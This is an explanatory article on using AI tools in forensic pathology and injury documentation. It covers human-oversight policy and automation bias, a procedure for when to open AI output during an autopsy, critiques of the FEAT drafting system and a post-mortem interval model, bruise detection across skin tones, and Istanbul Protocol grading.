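Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The rules then legitimise tools that governments should not be using, because officials can point to a human who will supposedly catch the mistakes. They also let vendors and agencies shift blame to that person.

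The pathologist with 40 drafts is a good example of his concern. Her office could call her the safeguard when it buys the software and the cause of the error when a report is wrong. Vendors also have an interest in this arrangement. Patient Safety Learning reports that industry respondents to the UK Commission's call for evidence supported "human-in-the-loop" safeguards, while health professionals and their organisations warned of over-reliance. The public also wanted clinicians to check AI decisions, so industry's support for these safeguards does not show bad faith.

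The AI Act does not depend on human oversight alone. Article 14 refers to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. This is a fair defence of oversight for high-risk tools, but a much weaker one for an AI tool that reads post-mortem scans and falls outside those rules, because the pathologist may be the only safeguard.

In some experiments, doctors were more accurate with AI than without it. This shows that the advice was useful, but not that the doctors supervised it well. In the lung trial, the software alone was more accurate than the pathologists using it. To show that oversight improves results, a study has to compare the supervised software with the software alone, on cases like those the office handles.

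Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. He does not propose letting algorithms decide by themselves. For a coroner's office, his proposal would mean testing the 40-report schedule before buying the software. Such a test would address much of his own objection, though a small county office may not have the staff or cases to run a convincing one.

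*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the current system for clinical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation safely, and that he wants policymakers to reduce that role. A regulator or a large hospital can detect a pattern of errors that one doctor would see as isolated cases. In forensic work, however, somebody has to defend the individual finding in court, and that person cannot answer questions about the body by citing the regulator's tests.

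Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this awareness is difficult to enforce and does not remove the bias. It also criticises the Act for directing the duty at providers, since the bias also depends on the conditions in which deployers use the system, including workload.

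A provider might try to comply by showing a warning each time the software opens. The pathologist would then be formally aware of automation bias, but would probably soon start dismissing the warning without reading it. An investigator could not prove from one missed fracture that she was unaware of the bias, since someone who is aware of it can miss a fracture too. Awareness also may not be enough, because in the trial with planted errors, flawed advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate it.

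A reasonable defence of the clause is that it is only one item in a list. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a warning label is poor evidence that they can. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the state of research on automation bias, and that deployers should be held to account along with providers. A standard could, for example, require a provider to measure how often users accept planted errors, which would give buyers a way to check awareness.

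These objections are persuasive against a rule that requires only that a human be involved, but less so against a test that an office can fail, provided that failing has consequences. If a reviewer cannot meet the five conditions for a particular tool, the office should change the conditions of her review, restrict the tool to a task she can check, or stop using it, because adding another signature would not solve the problem.

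Tambone and colleagues argue that what can reasonably be expected of professionals depends partly on the conditions their organisation creates, so requiring them to verify output is not meaningful without the time and support to do it. They also caution that an organisation's failings do not automatically release professionals from their own obligations. The pathologist who is handed the 40 drafts would be wise to sign only the reports she has been able to check, and to tell the office in writing why the others are waiting.

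## Using AI output in an autopsy

A pathologist can dissect a body only once, so she has to decide beforehand when to look at AI output. If she opens it first, she may search only the areas the software flags. If she leaves it until last, she may learn of an injury after she has cut through it. The procedure below is meant to limit both risks.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. The evidence for controlling the order of information comes from experiments that gave forensic pathologists and other death investigators accounts of the circumstances, not AI output. The evidence on AI advice comes from the clinical trials described earlier.

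### The procedure in order

1. State the question. The pathologist writes down what the investigation needs to know, such as whether anyone compressed the neck, and which parts of the body she will examine whatever the software reports.
2. Examine the body and the images. She reads the original scan with the software's marks switched off, examines the outside of the body and dissects it.
3. Record an independent first finding. She enters the cause and manner of death as she sees them, with her doubts, in a record that stamps the time and keeps earlier versions.
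4. Reveal the AI output. The system logs when she opened it.
5. Settle each disagreement against tissue or images. She goes back to the specimen, the slide or the scan, because rereading the software's explanation would only tell her again what it concluded.
6. Seek a second pathologist if the AI output changed the cause or manner. The second pathologist examines the evidence before seeing the AI output or the first pathologist's conclusion.
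7. Keep the material for re-examination, including the scan, photographs, slides, tissue and blood samples, and the AI output itself.
8. Sign.

A tool that marks scans needs a short version of steps 2 to 4 before dissection as well, for reasons that come up below.

The first finding is provisional because some results take weeks to arrive. *Accuracy and validity of determined cause of death and manner of death* (Shergill, Conner and colleagues, 2024) compared one experienced pathologist's conclusions at the end of dissection with his final reports in 952 Californian autopsies. The diagnosis changed in 380 of them. He had expected most of these changes, as when he left a case pending toxicology and the results then explained the death. But he had not expected the change in 162 cases, or 17 percent of all the autopsies, and toxicology accounted for 136 of those. None of the changed cases was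 a suspicious death or a homicide.

The form should accept "pending" as a first finding, because some pathologists will guess if they have to name a cause. It also needs a new entry each time the pathologist receives a test result or an AI draft. Suppose she writes "heart disease" on Monday, opens an AI draft on Tuesday, receives the toxicology on Wednesday and signs the case as an overdose on Friday. Unless she made an entry between the draft and the toxicology, nobody can tell whether the draft or the toxicology changed her mind.

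Few offices could give every case the second review in step 6. Solomon, Gascho and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of postmortem investigation*, estimate that the United States has about 750 full-time, board-certified forensic pathologists, perhaps half of what it needs. An office could instead require a second review when the pathologist changes the cause or manner of death after seeing the AI output, which would cover the cases in which the software mattered most. This would miss mistakes that the pathologist and the software both make, so the office would still need a fixed list of deaths that always get a second review.

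Some disagreements will remain after step 5. Neither tissue nor a scan can show whether a man jumped from a balcony or fell. If the pathologist disagrees with the software's output on a question like that, she should say what evidence would decide it. If nobody can obtain that evidence, she should consider leaving the manner of death undetermined.

### Sequential unmasking and the quarrel over context

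Linear sequential unmasking, which gives an examiner information in a fixed order, began in forensic comparison work. A fingerprint examiner, for instance, records the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print, so that the suspect's print can't influence how she interprets unclear details.

Pathologists cannot work quite like that, since they often need to know the circumstances to decide the manner of death, as in the Montana prison death. In 2021, *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, by Dror, Melinek and colleagues, set off a bitter argument about how much this context biases pathologists. The paper reported two sets of data. The first was ten years of Nevada death certificates for children under six, in which pathologists were more likely to rule a death a homicide rather than an accident if the child was Black than if the child was White. Certificates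 alone cannot separate bias from real differences in how the children died.

The second was an experiment in which 133 members of NAME, the medical examiners' association, received identical medical information about a young girl's death. Some read that she was White and that her grandmother had found her, others that she was Black and that her mother's boyfriend had found her. Jeff Kukucka, one of the researchers, gives some of the results in the magazine *For the Defense*. Many participants answered "undetermined". Among those who read about the White girl and her grandmother, 28 percent ruled the death an accident and 13 percent a homicide. In the other group, homicide rulings outnumbered accident rulings.

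The New Republic reports that participants were five times more likely to rule homicide for the Black child than for the White one. Five times 13 percent would be 65 percent, which is high for an experiment in which so many people answered "undetermined". The ratio may compare homicide with accident rulings within one group, so anyone quoting it in court should check it against the original paper.

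The study drew a fierce backlash, including several commentaries in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Gill, Pinneri and colleagues (2021) wrote one from the National Association of Medical Examiners, and Speth, Avedschmidt and colleagues (2021), a group of 23, wrote another. Forensic pathologists mainly objected that circumstances are legitimate medical evidence, so using them is not bias. The experiment also changed race and caregiver together, so it cannot show which of them affected the rulings. A pathologist might defend considering the caregiver while agreeing that race should not matter.

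Kukucka answers that "undetermined" was the most justifiable ruling on the information given, which implies that neither detail should have led anyone to a firm ruling. Dror's later submission to the National Academies, *Cognitive bias*, accepts that forensic pathologists "require context to do their job", so the two sides are closer than their quarrel suggests. Dror asks which context pathologists should use, how they should use it, and whether their reports show what effect it had.

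The objection about the caregiver is reasonable for an investigation, since detectives should look harder at some households than others, but it is weaker for the ruling. If the boyfriend's presence persuades a pathologist to write "homicide", and a prosecutor then presents both the ruling and his presence to a jury, the jury counts the same fact twice. Expectations about which children are victims of homicide also come partly from earlier rulings, so a bias in those rulings could sustain itself.

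### What happened when researchers changed the order

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that varied the order directly. The researchers sent four cases of a single gunshot wound to people who work in death investigation, and 252 responded. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. Half of the groups also received a history and scene photographs that pointed to suicide, and the other half received versions that pointed to homicide. Some participants saw this context before the autopsy photographs and some saw it after, and they chose a manner of death at each stage.

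With the suicide context, participants made 153 final rulings of suicide and 25 of homicide. With the homicide context, they made 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide. These counts are not error rates, because the two contexts described different events and it was sensible to rule differently on them. In the suicide version of one case, officers lost sight of a woman and heard a single shot, while in the homicide version officers opened fire on her. The experiment does show that the wounds alone gave little basis for a ruling on manner of death, so the ruling depends heavily on who provides the account of the death.

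Dror and colleagues report that decisions changed by 45.4 percent when the context came second and by 16.3 percent when it came first. Their method counts net shifts between categories, so two people who changed their answers in opposite directions cancel out, and the true share of people who changed their minds could be higher. In every group, more than a third of the answers were missing.

Showing AI output last may give it more influence than showing it first. In the counts published by Dror and colleagues, participants who saw the suicide context after the photographs and ended with a ruling of suicide or homicide chose suicide in 94 of 99 rulings. Those who saw the same context first and the photographs last chose suicide in 59 of 79. The context seems to have had more influence when it came last. Dror and colleagues did not test this comparison, and an AI output is not a police narrative,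 but the pattern is consistent with what happened to the physicians who committed to an answer and then dropped it for the software's.

### Where AI output fits in the order

An expanded version of sequential unmasking, called LSU-E, ranks information by how objective it is, how relevant it is to the question, and how strongly it could bias the examiner. Dror and colleagues stress that the aim is to make practitioners think about the order in which they consider information, not to deprive them of information they need. The method also calls for a record of what the examiner knew and when.

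AI output can rank high or low on these criteria, depending largely on what the software was given. A detector given only the scan can misread it but cannot repeat a detective's theory, whereas an LLM given the whole file can. If the file includes a statement that the dead man was suicidal, the LLM's draft may present suicide as a medical conclusion. A pathologist who had deliberately put off reading that statement would then encounter its claim anyway, in more authoritative wording.

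| AI output | What it draws on | When to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on a scan | The scan alone | After reading the scan, before dissection |
| Labels on tissue slides | The slides alone | After reading the slides |
| Estimate of time since death | A blood sample or measurements | After recording one's own range |
| Summary of the case file | Police, medical and witness documents | After reading the documents that bear on the question |
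| Draft cause and manner of death | Everything the office supplied | Last, after the first finding |

This order is a judgement based on the three criteria, and no experiment has compared it with other orders. Miziara and Miziara point out that heat damage and uneven fixation and staining can also cause errors in software developed on patients' tissue, so slides need particular care.

### AI before dissection or after it

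One reason to examine a scan before dissection is that dissection destroys evidence. Gas in the heart, which can be a sign that air entered the circulation, escapes when the pathologist opens the chest. Dissection also moves bone fragments. Solomon and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of autopsy, because a finding that nobody noticed or documented is lost permanently. A scan made beforehand shows the body undisturbed and can guide the dissection. Staff can usually scan the body between its arrival and the start of the autopsy.

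Most of these benefits come from the scan rather than the software that reads it. The gas remains on the images whether or not an algorithm marks it, so a pathologist can still find it by running the software the next day. Running the software early helps only when the human reader has missed a finding that the office needs to act on before or during dissection, such as by collecting the gas or approaching a fracture from a different side. This will not happen often, but it could decide the outcome of a case.

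The argument for waiting to look at the software's output is that it keeps the pathologist's search independent. A pathologist who starts from the software's marks may stop searching once she has explained them all. A blank result could be worse, since it may persuade her to skip part of the dissection. If the software marks a fracture that isn't there, she will cut down to the bone and find it intact, but if it misses a fracture and she therefore leaves the area alone, she won't expose the bone that would reveal the error.

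This difference suggests a rule that early AI output may add to the dissection but never reduce it. The pathologist first reads the scan without the AI's marks and records what she sees and where she plans to dissect. She then opens the marks, adds any area they flag, and dissects. She doesn't open any AI opinion on cause or manner until she has recorded her first finding. The rule takes some extra time, since many early marks will be false when the injury is rare, but it keeps nearly all the benefit of early marks with much less risk to her independence.

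Examining a scan before seeing the software's marks requires someone who can read scans. If nobody in the office can, the software's reading becomes the first finding by default. Scans are easy to send, so the office could have a radiologist elsewhere read them before anyone opens the marks.

The rule matters most in offices that also use scans to decide which bodies need an autopsy. Solomon and colleagues describe such triage as a useful answer to the shortage of pathologists. A scan can replace the autopsy under specific conditions, but a blank AI output should never be the reason for skipping it.

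### FEAT, a system that drafts the opinion

FEAT, short for "Forensic Agent", takes the written record of a death and produces a long analysis and a short conclusion on the cause. It is a "multi-agent" system, in which several language models with different instructions each do part of the work and pass on the results. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained and tested FEAT on 7,748 death investigation records from six Chinese institutions.

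1. A planner divides the case into tasks, such as assessing the injuries or checking for poisoning.
2. "Local solvers" carry out the tasks. For each one, a router decides whether the model can answer directly or should first search the web, forensic textbooks or medical papers, or query a medical LLM.
3. A reflection and memory module filters the answers, stores short summaries of them and sends the case back to the planner if it detects gaps or contradictions.
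4. A "global solver" retrieves up to four expert analyses of other deaths as models of style and writes the long analysis.
5. An expert may review and amend that analysis. This step is optional.
6. A smaller language model, which the team trained on 6,739 expert analyses, turns the long analysis into the cause of death.

This design could weaken oversight in two ways. The filter in the third step keeps a statement only if it agrees with the background information the user supplied. This should remove fabricated statements, but if the background includes a false account of a fall, the filter could also remove the observation that contradicts it. The human review comes before the last model writes the conclusion, so an expert could approve a sound analysis and never see the sentence that goes on the certificate. A pathologist who uses such a system should compare the final conclusion with the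 analysis she approved.

#### Why similar wording is not a correct cause

Shen and colleagues measured FEAT mainly by how closely its text resembled an expert's. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, that represents its content. If *a* is the vector for FEAT's text and *b* the vector for the expert's, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

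Across the six institutions, FEAT averaged 83.2 to 91.5 percent on the long analyses and 76.5 to 90.0 percent on the short conclusions. It beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another multi-agent system, all of which are now old. The paper calls the score for conclusions "accuracy", but it measures similarity, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that nine in ten conclusions were right.

Suppose the expert wrote "asphyxia due to compression of the neck by hands" and the system wrote "asphyxia due to compression of the neck by hanging". The system's answer would probably score high because the sentences share a subject and most of their words, even though the first describes a probable homicide and the second a probable suicide. A correct conclusion in unfamiliar wording could easily score lower. FEAT also had an advantage in wording because its final model had learned from thousands of conclusions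 written at the institutions that supplied the test cases. FEAT may well have named the right cause more often than its rivals, but this score is not enough to establish whether it did.

A more useful test would have pathologists judge whether each conclusion gives the same cause of death as the reference, and then report the number of mismatches for each kind of death. Readers could then see how often the system misclassified a strangling as a hanging.

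The test cases were also easier than ordinary casework. An AI classifier and then senior pathologists selected 5,068 records with complete documents and a clear cause of death, and the team drew the 1,009 test cases from those. The other 2,680 records, which were less complete or had rarer causes, went into the training material. The test of FEAT therefore included few of the deaths for which a pathologist would most want help.

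#### What the expert ratings add

Four forensic pathologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then compared three reports on each of 125 test cases without knowing which was which: one by FEAT alone, one by FEAT with human review, and the original expert report. On four measures of quality, including reasoning and knowledge, the reviewed version scored 6.8 points higher than FEAT alone and 5.4 points higher than the original.

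This is encouraging for human review, but the reviewers were doctoral students in forensic medicine, and no students wrote reports without FEAT. The gain could come from the students, from the system, or from giving each case a second round of work. Nobody planted wrong causes of death in the drafts to see whether the students would catch them. At least three of the four raters' institutions also had researchers among the paper's authors, so a replication by outside researchers would be valuable.

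The raters also graded FEAT's unaided reports on another 125 cases. They judged 78 to 85 percent fully acceptable on understanding the case, following standards, reasoning and weighing alternative diagnoses. But they found only 33.2 percent reliable and directly usable, and 64.4 percent only partly usable, so most were not ready to sign.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight remains essential and that FEAT has not met China's legal requirements for court testimony or death certification. FEAT produces a draft in less than ten minutes. In the procedure above, that speed is harmless as long as nobody opens the draft before step 4.

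### What range to report for time since death

A number can look more certain than a drafted opinion because it comes without reasoning the pathologist can check. Magnusson, Söderberg and colleagues (2026), in *The human metabolome and machine learning improves predictions of the post-mortem interval*, trained a neural network to estimate time since death from blood. They reused routine toxicology data from 4,876 Swedish autopsies, which included measurements of thousands of small molecules whose levels change as a body breaks down. Body temperature stops being useful for estimating time since death within about a day, so a method that works later would fill a gap.

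The network's estimates were off by an average of 1.45 days on cases it had not seen before, and by 1.78 days on 512 cases from another year and another instrument. Reporting an estimate as "plus or minus a day and a half" would be misleading, because an average error does not give the range likely to contain the true value. The median error on the first test was 1.03 days, so a range of one day either way would have missed the true value in about half of the cases.

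The paper also gives ranges that contain 95 percent of the network's estimates. The range was 2.5 to 5.9 days for people who had been dead for three days, and 4.2 to 8.3 days for those dead for seven. Each range shows the spread of estimates for a known interval. A pathologist has only the estimate, so she needs to work backwards to the true intervals that could have produced it.

Suppose the network estimates five days since death for an autopsy on the morning of 20 March. Five falls inside the ranges for both three days and seven. The pathologist cannot exclude either, so she should report nothing narrower than 13 to 17 March. The true limits may lie even further out. If a reliable witness saw the person alive on the evening of the 14th, she can rule out the earlier dates, but her report should attribute this to the witness, not the blood test.

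An office could work out a proper range from its own records. It would collect past cases with a known date of death and a prediction close to five days, then find the shortest and longest true intervals among them. If *n* past cases are comparable with the new one, the range between those two values will contain the new case's true interval with a probability of about (n − 1) / (n + 1). A probability of 95 percent requires 39 cases.

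The network also overestimates short intervals and underestimates long ones, probably because most of its training cases fell in between. For people who had been dead for one day, its estimates were 1.79 days too long on average, and Magnusson and colleagues say that accurate predictions at that point are not feasible. A good overall average can easily hide this weakness. For example, the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in forensic science* lists this study among those that were particularly promising for early estimates.

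A reviewer should also check what the interval measures. The network estimates the time from the date of death to the autopsy, so an estimate of five days includes any days in the mortuary refrigerator. Its training cases were adults, usually cooled within 48 hours of death, and for 922 of them the date of death was only probable. The network cannot support an estimate in hours, and it offers little guidance for a body left outdoors for a week in hot weather. Magnusson and colleagues want further validation before wide use. Until an office has done its own validation, the pathologist would be safer recording her own range first, then looking again if the network's figure is far from it.

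### A worked case with a missed neck injury

The following case is invented. A man calls an ambulance and says that his 46-year-old wife has fallen down the stairs after drinking. The crew finds her dead. The police see no sign of a struggle, and the next morning her body goes through a CT scanner.

At 8.10 the pathologist writes down the question: what caused the death, and could another person have brought it about? The only account comes from someone who was alone with the deceased. The standing list at the pathologist's office requires a dissection of the neck in layers for such deaths, so she adds it to the plan.

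She finds a bruise on the back of the head, a faint one under the left side of the jaw, and a few pinpoint bleeds in the lower eyelids. On the scan she sees a thin film of blood over the brain and no skull fracture. She notices nothing wrong in the neck. At 9.25 she records that the head injury looks too small to explain the death and that neck compression is possible.

Five minutes later she opens the software's marks, which show the blood over the brain and nothing in the neck. Both she and the software have missed a fracture of the left upper horn of the thyroid cartilage, a thin spur beside the voice box.

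She finds the fracture by dissecting the neck, which she committed to doing before she saw any AI output. A blank result cannot remove anything from her plan, so she goes ahead. She takes out the brain and chest organs first, so that blood drains from the neck and her own cutting is less likely to cause bleeding that looks like an injury. She finds bleeding in the muscles on both sides of the neck and, under it, the broken horn, with blood around the break. She photographs each layer, samples the tissue for microscopy and keeps the voice box.

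At 13.15 she records her first finding as compression of the neck, probable homicide, with toxicology pending. She opens the LLM's draft only after recording this. The draft gives the cause of death as a head injury from a fall and the manner as accident, citing the husband's statement and the clear neck scan.

She now has a disagreement to settle. On the thinnest slices of the scan, she can make out a faint line at the horn that she had overlooked that morning. She also considers whether the edge of a stair could have broken the horn. It could have, but a single blow would not easily explain bleeding on both sides of the neck together with the bleeds in the eyelids. The microscopy supports an injury during life. The toxicology shows a lot of alcohol and nothing else that would account for the death.

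The AI output has not changed her conclusion, so step 6 does not require a second pathologist. Her office asks for one in every probable homicide anyway, so a colleague examines the photographs, slides and voice box before reading either opinion. He agrees on the cause but wants the report to mention the stair edge as a less likely explanation. She adds it and signs.

If she had opened the draft first, she might have accepted the fall as the explanation, skipped the layered dissection and removed the neck organs in one piece, which can break the horn. If the body had then been cremated, the only trace of the injury would have been a faint line on a scan that she and the software had both classed as normal.

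## Using AI to document injuries in living people

A living patient can tell the examiner what happened, object to a photograph and return a week later to be examined again. But most wounds from ill-treatment heal within a few weeks and leave either no scar or one that could have many causes, according to the Istanbul Protocol, the UN's manual on documenting torture. After that, photographs and notes may be the main medical evidence of an assault, and software may have altered the photographs and written the notes.

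The manual covers torture, but its medical advice on bruises and scars is just as useful for assault, domestic violence and suspected child abuse. Documenting injuries in all of these cases involves four tasks that need different checks.

| Act | What AI might do | What the examiner should check |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the injury | Correct the colours in a phone photograph | Compare the picture with the skin while the patient is still in the room |
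| Describing it | Write "linear bruise, left forearm, 6 cm" | Check the side, site, size and shape against the body |
| Estimating its age or mechanism | Label a bruise as two days old, or a wound as an exit wound | Find out how the tool performed on similar injuries, skin and cameras |
| Judging how well it fits the person's account | Write "consistent with a fall" | Reach her own opinion first, from the whole examination |

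An early mistake affects every later step. If a phone camera removes the yellow from a photograph of a bruise, an LLM can describe the photograph accurately and still describe the bruise incorrectly.

### How software changes a photograph

A phone processes what its sensor records before it saves an ordinary picture. The details vary by device and settings, but the process may include these steps:

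1. **Colour correction.** The phone estimates the colour of the light and rescales the red, green and blue values to cancel it. Suppose a grey card in the picture comes out as 140 red, 120 green and 100 blue. Multiplying these by 0.86, 1 and 1.2 makes the card neutral again. Without a card, the software has to guess. One simple method assumes that the scene is grey on average, which is untrue of a close-up of skin, so it could take some of the red out of a bruise.
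2. **Noise reduction.** The software smooths out speckle, and pinpoint bleeds can look like speckle.
3. **Sharpening.** The software increases the contrast at edges. A diffuse bruise may then seem to have a definite border, which could mislead an examiner who compares its outline with a belt buckle.
4. **Generative enhancement.** A model replaces blurred areas with detail that resembles its training pictures. It could erase a bruise as a blemish, or draw a clear pattern where the original had only a blur. The added detail is not evidence of anything on this patient's skin.
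5. **Sending.** A messaging app may shrink the file and remove the date and camera settings.

Analysis software also changes the image. Aminfar, Scafide and colleagues (2026) trained the bruise detector in *Evaluation Framework for Bruise Detection* on photographs shrunk from 6,024 by 4,022 pixels to 224 by 224, leaving about one pixel for every 480 in the original. A clinician who reviews the detector's marks on the full-size photograph can see detail that was missing from the version the software analysed.

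The office should therefore keep:

- the original file as it left the camera, in raw format if the device offers one, with its date and settings;
- a hash of that file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file;
- every edited copy, with the name of the software and a list of the changes;
- the exact image that the AI tool received, and its output.

The pictures also need references inside the frame. Physicians for Human Rights' *medical photography* page says that the first picture should identify the person, with the injury visible if possible, and that every close-up needs a scale, preferably a tape measure. The Istanbul Protocol's advice on photography, as reproduced by the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, allows phones and tablets but says clinicians should always include rulers and colour scales. The colour scale has to be in the same light as the injury,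 or colour correction based on it will be wrong.

The camera should face the skin squarely. From 45 degrees, a 4 cm bruise can look less than 3 cm long. A right-angled ruler laid flat beside the bruise reveals the distortion because one arm looks shorter than the other.

Sometimes only an enhanced copy survives, perhaps because the patient deleted the original to hide it from a partner. That copy may still show that she had a mark on her arm, but the examiner should not rely on its colour, edges or fine pattern.

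### Wound classifiers

The evidence on wound classifiers comes from forensic research, but little of it resembles an examination of a living patient. In their review, Orsini and colleagues give an accuracy range of 88 to 98 percent for gunshot wounds. The lower figure comes from Cheng and colleagues' model, which used 2,418 images showing 2,028 entry wounds and 1,314 exit wounds. In their table of studies, Orsini and colleagues describe these only as digital images, without stating which institution took them or whether the people survived.

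Orsini and colleagues report that the model correctly labelled 88.19 percent of entry wounds and 87.71 percent of exit wounds in the test. If a patient has one of each and the errors are independent, the model would label both correctly in about 77 percent of cases. In the rest, it would mislabel at least one wound, which might make the shot appear to have come from the wrong direction.

The 98 percent figure comes from the 204 piglet photographs mentioned earlier. A carcass doesn't swell or heal, and no surgeon has cut away its damaged tissue, so this result is weak evidence of how well the AI would work on patients in an emergency department.

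Most assaults outside gun crime leave blunter injuries, such as the bruises and abrasions that Zimmerman and colleagues' networks often mistook for background.

### Bruises and skin tone

Aminfar and colleagues tested bruise detection across six skin tones. They used 6,452 photographs, some in ordinary white light and most in narrow bands of violet and blue light, viewed through coloured filters. Blood pigments absorb these wavelengths strongly, so a bruise stands out more from the skin around it.

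The original collection contained relatively few pictures of dark skin. The researchers built a second version with equal numbers for each skin tone and retrained the detector. The table gives the percentage of test photographs in which the detector missed a bruise entirely or drew too many boxes.

| Skin tone | Missed, original data | Missed, balanced data | Too many boxes, original data | Too many boxes, balanced data |
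|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 8.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| Light | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Intermediate | 8.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Tan | 15.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Brown | 12.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Dark | 14.9 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 11.9 |

With the original data, the detector missed bruises about twice as often on dark skin as on light skin. Balancing the data removed most of that gap, and the improvement was statistically significant for intermediate, brown and dark skin. However, it also produced more surplus boxes, mostly several overlapping ones on the same bruise. Counting each box as a separate bruise could make one blow look like several in a report.

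The comparison is imperfect because Aminfar and colleagues balanced the collection before dividing it into training and test pictures, and so tested the two versions on different photographs. They also kept only pictures in which every annotator was sure of a bruise, leaving out 4,022 others that probably include many faint bruises. Because every test picture contained a bruise, the test cannot show how often the software would mark one on healthy skin.

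Lighting made at least as much difference as skin tone. The detector failed on about 26 percent of photographs taken in white light, compared with 5 to 10 percent of those taken in violet or blue light, depending on the filter. A clinic with only a phone and a ceiling lamp can expect a failure rate closer to 26 percent.

The detector also did worse on new injuries. Every injury in the main test set also appeared in the training pictures. The detector found 84 percent of bruises when the injuries had appeared in those pictures and 73 percent when they had not. The lower figure is the better guide for a new patient, but it still comes from photographs taken under the same controlled conditions.

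Violet and blue light also has weaknesses as a way to find bruises. *Examining the use of alternative light sources in medico-legal assessments*, a 2024 systematic review by Tyr, Heldring and Zilg, includes studies with samples of only 18, 25 and 53. Two of those three studies don't report skin colour, and the third sample was 83 percent white. Aminfar and colleagues also cite work on pigskin in which such light picked out areas with no bruise. If a mark shows up only under special light, the examiner would do better to describe it as an area that looks darker under that light than to call it a bruise.

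When the software finds nothing, the examiner still has to look at and feel the skin, because the lack of a visible bruise does not rule out a blow. The UN manual warns that bruises can be hard to see on dark skin but will be tender to the touch, and that deep bruises may take several days to appear. It recommends re-examining a person who reports a blow but has no bruise.

### Flags for possible partner violence

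Some hospital software searches a patient's history for signs of abuse instead of analysing one injury. Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, trained models on the records of 841 women who had enrolled in a US hospital's domestic abuse programme and 5,212 similar women with no recorded abuse. The models used coded data and clinical notes, including radiologists' written reports, but not the scans or photographs. This was clinical research intended to find patients who might need help.

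The best model had an AUC of 0.88, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen woman from the abuse programme above a randomly chosen comparison patient 88 percent of the time. The AUC was 0.82 at a second hospital in the same network, and 0.84 for women with a recorded diagnosis of abuse who had not joined the programme.

Gu and colleagues also report that the model flagged 80.6 percent of one later group before they sought help, on average more than three years ahead. That figure is harder to interpret, partly because they labelled every visit by a woman in the programme as a case of partner violence, including visits that may have preceded any abuse. The model also makes a new prediction each day a patient comes in, so it has many chances to be wrong. At the chosen threshold, it correctly cleared a little over 73 percent of the comparison group. If the predictions were independent and each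 had a 27 percent chance of a false alarm, 79 percent of women with no abuse would be flagged at least once in five visits. Predictions about the same woman are not independent, so the real share would be lower. Readers need to know how many comparison patients the model ever flagged to judge the 80.6 percent.

An AI flag can be a good reason to ask a patient, in private, whether she is safe at home. It is not evidence of how she was injured, and a medico-legal report should not use it as such. Gu and colleagues warn that a false flag can cause distress, lead to unnecessary intervention and damage her trust in her clinician. A correct flag can also endanger her if a violent partner can see her online record.

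### The Istanbul Protocol's five grades

The last of the four acts is judging how well an injury fits the person's account. The UN manual has five grades for this, which depend largely on what else could have caused the injury:

- **Not consistent with:** the event described could not have caused it.
- **Consistent with:** the event could have caused it, but so could many other things.
- **Highly consistent with:** the event could have caused it, and there are few other possible causes.
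- **Typical of:** this kind of event usually leaves such an injury, though other causes are possible.
- **Diagnostic of:** nothing else could have caused it.

Few injuries reach the top grade. A nearly hairless band around the wrist or ankle, left by tight binding over a long time, may reach it because no other injury or skin disease explains such a mark. Lasting skin changes from blows are usually non-specific.

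The examiner uses the same grades for her overall opinion, which counts for more than the grade of any single mark. In *Documentation of human rights abuses among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar*, the doctors first judged each wound against the person's testimony and any records, then judged the evaluation as a whole.

The grade depends on how well an injury matches an account of its cause, so it cannot be determined from a photograph alone. The same round scar might be highly consistent with a cigarette burn and not consistent with a knife wound. Software given both the photograph and the account would still lack other evidence the manual lists as relevant, including psychological findings, test results and knowledge of how torturers operate in the region.

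Some injuries do not show on the skin. *Medico-legal assessment of physical abuses in asylum cases* describes 130 cases, and in 33 of them scans revealed damage to bones or internal organs although the person had no visible scars. A tool that analysed only photographs would have had nothing to assess in those 33 cases. *The role of forensic imaging in the allegations of torture*, a literature review, found no imaging features specific to torture, so when a scan reveals an old fracture, someone still has to ask how it happened.

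Photographs can also make harmless marks look like injuries. Pale, symmetrical lines on the lower back may be stretch marks. The UN manual notes that a person who was beaten there may not have known about them before the examination, and may sincerely believe that the beating caused them. A classifier trained to find whip scars could easily make the same mistake. An examiner can consider growth, pregnancy and weight gain, and can conclude that the lines are stretch marks without doubting the rest of the person's account.

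LLMs add another risk because they rephrase text. A model asked to make a report read better might swap the grades "consistent with" and "highly consistent with", which are close in ordinary English, without anyone noticing. The examiner should enter the grade herself, in a field the software cannot edit, and check which scale her office uses. *Tortures alleged by migrants in Italy* examined 196 cases in which doctors had replaced the five grades with "compatible", "incompatible" and "inconclusive". A model trained on those reports could not learn to distinguish a scar with many possible causes from one with a single cause.

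Sometimes a medical record has too little detail to grade. For *Medical Evidence of Human Rights Violations against Non-Arabic-Speaking Civilians in Darfur*, two doctors reviewed medical records without seeing each other's assessments. They first decided whether each record had enough detail to support an opinion, and graded only those that did. Anyone who reviews AI-drafted reports should take the same first step, because a fluent draft can make incomplete notes look complete. This matters particularly for asylum claims, where the AI Act's high-risk rules probably cover the use of AI to draft reports.

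### AI-drafted notes and reports

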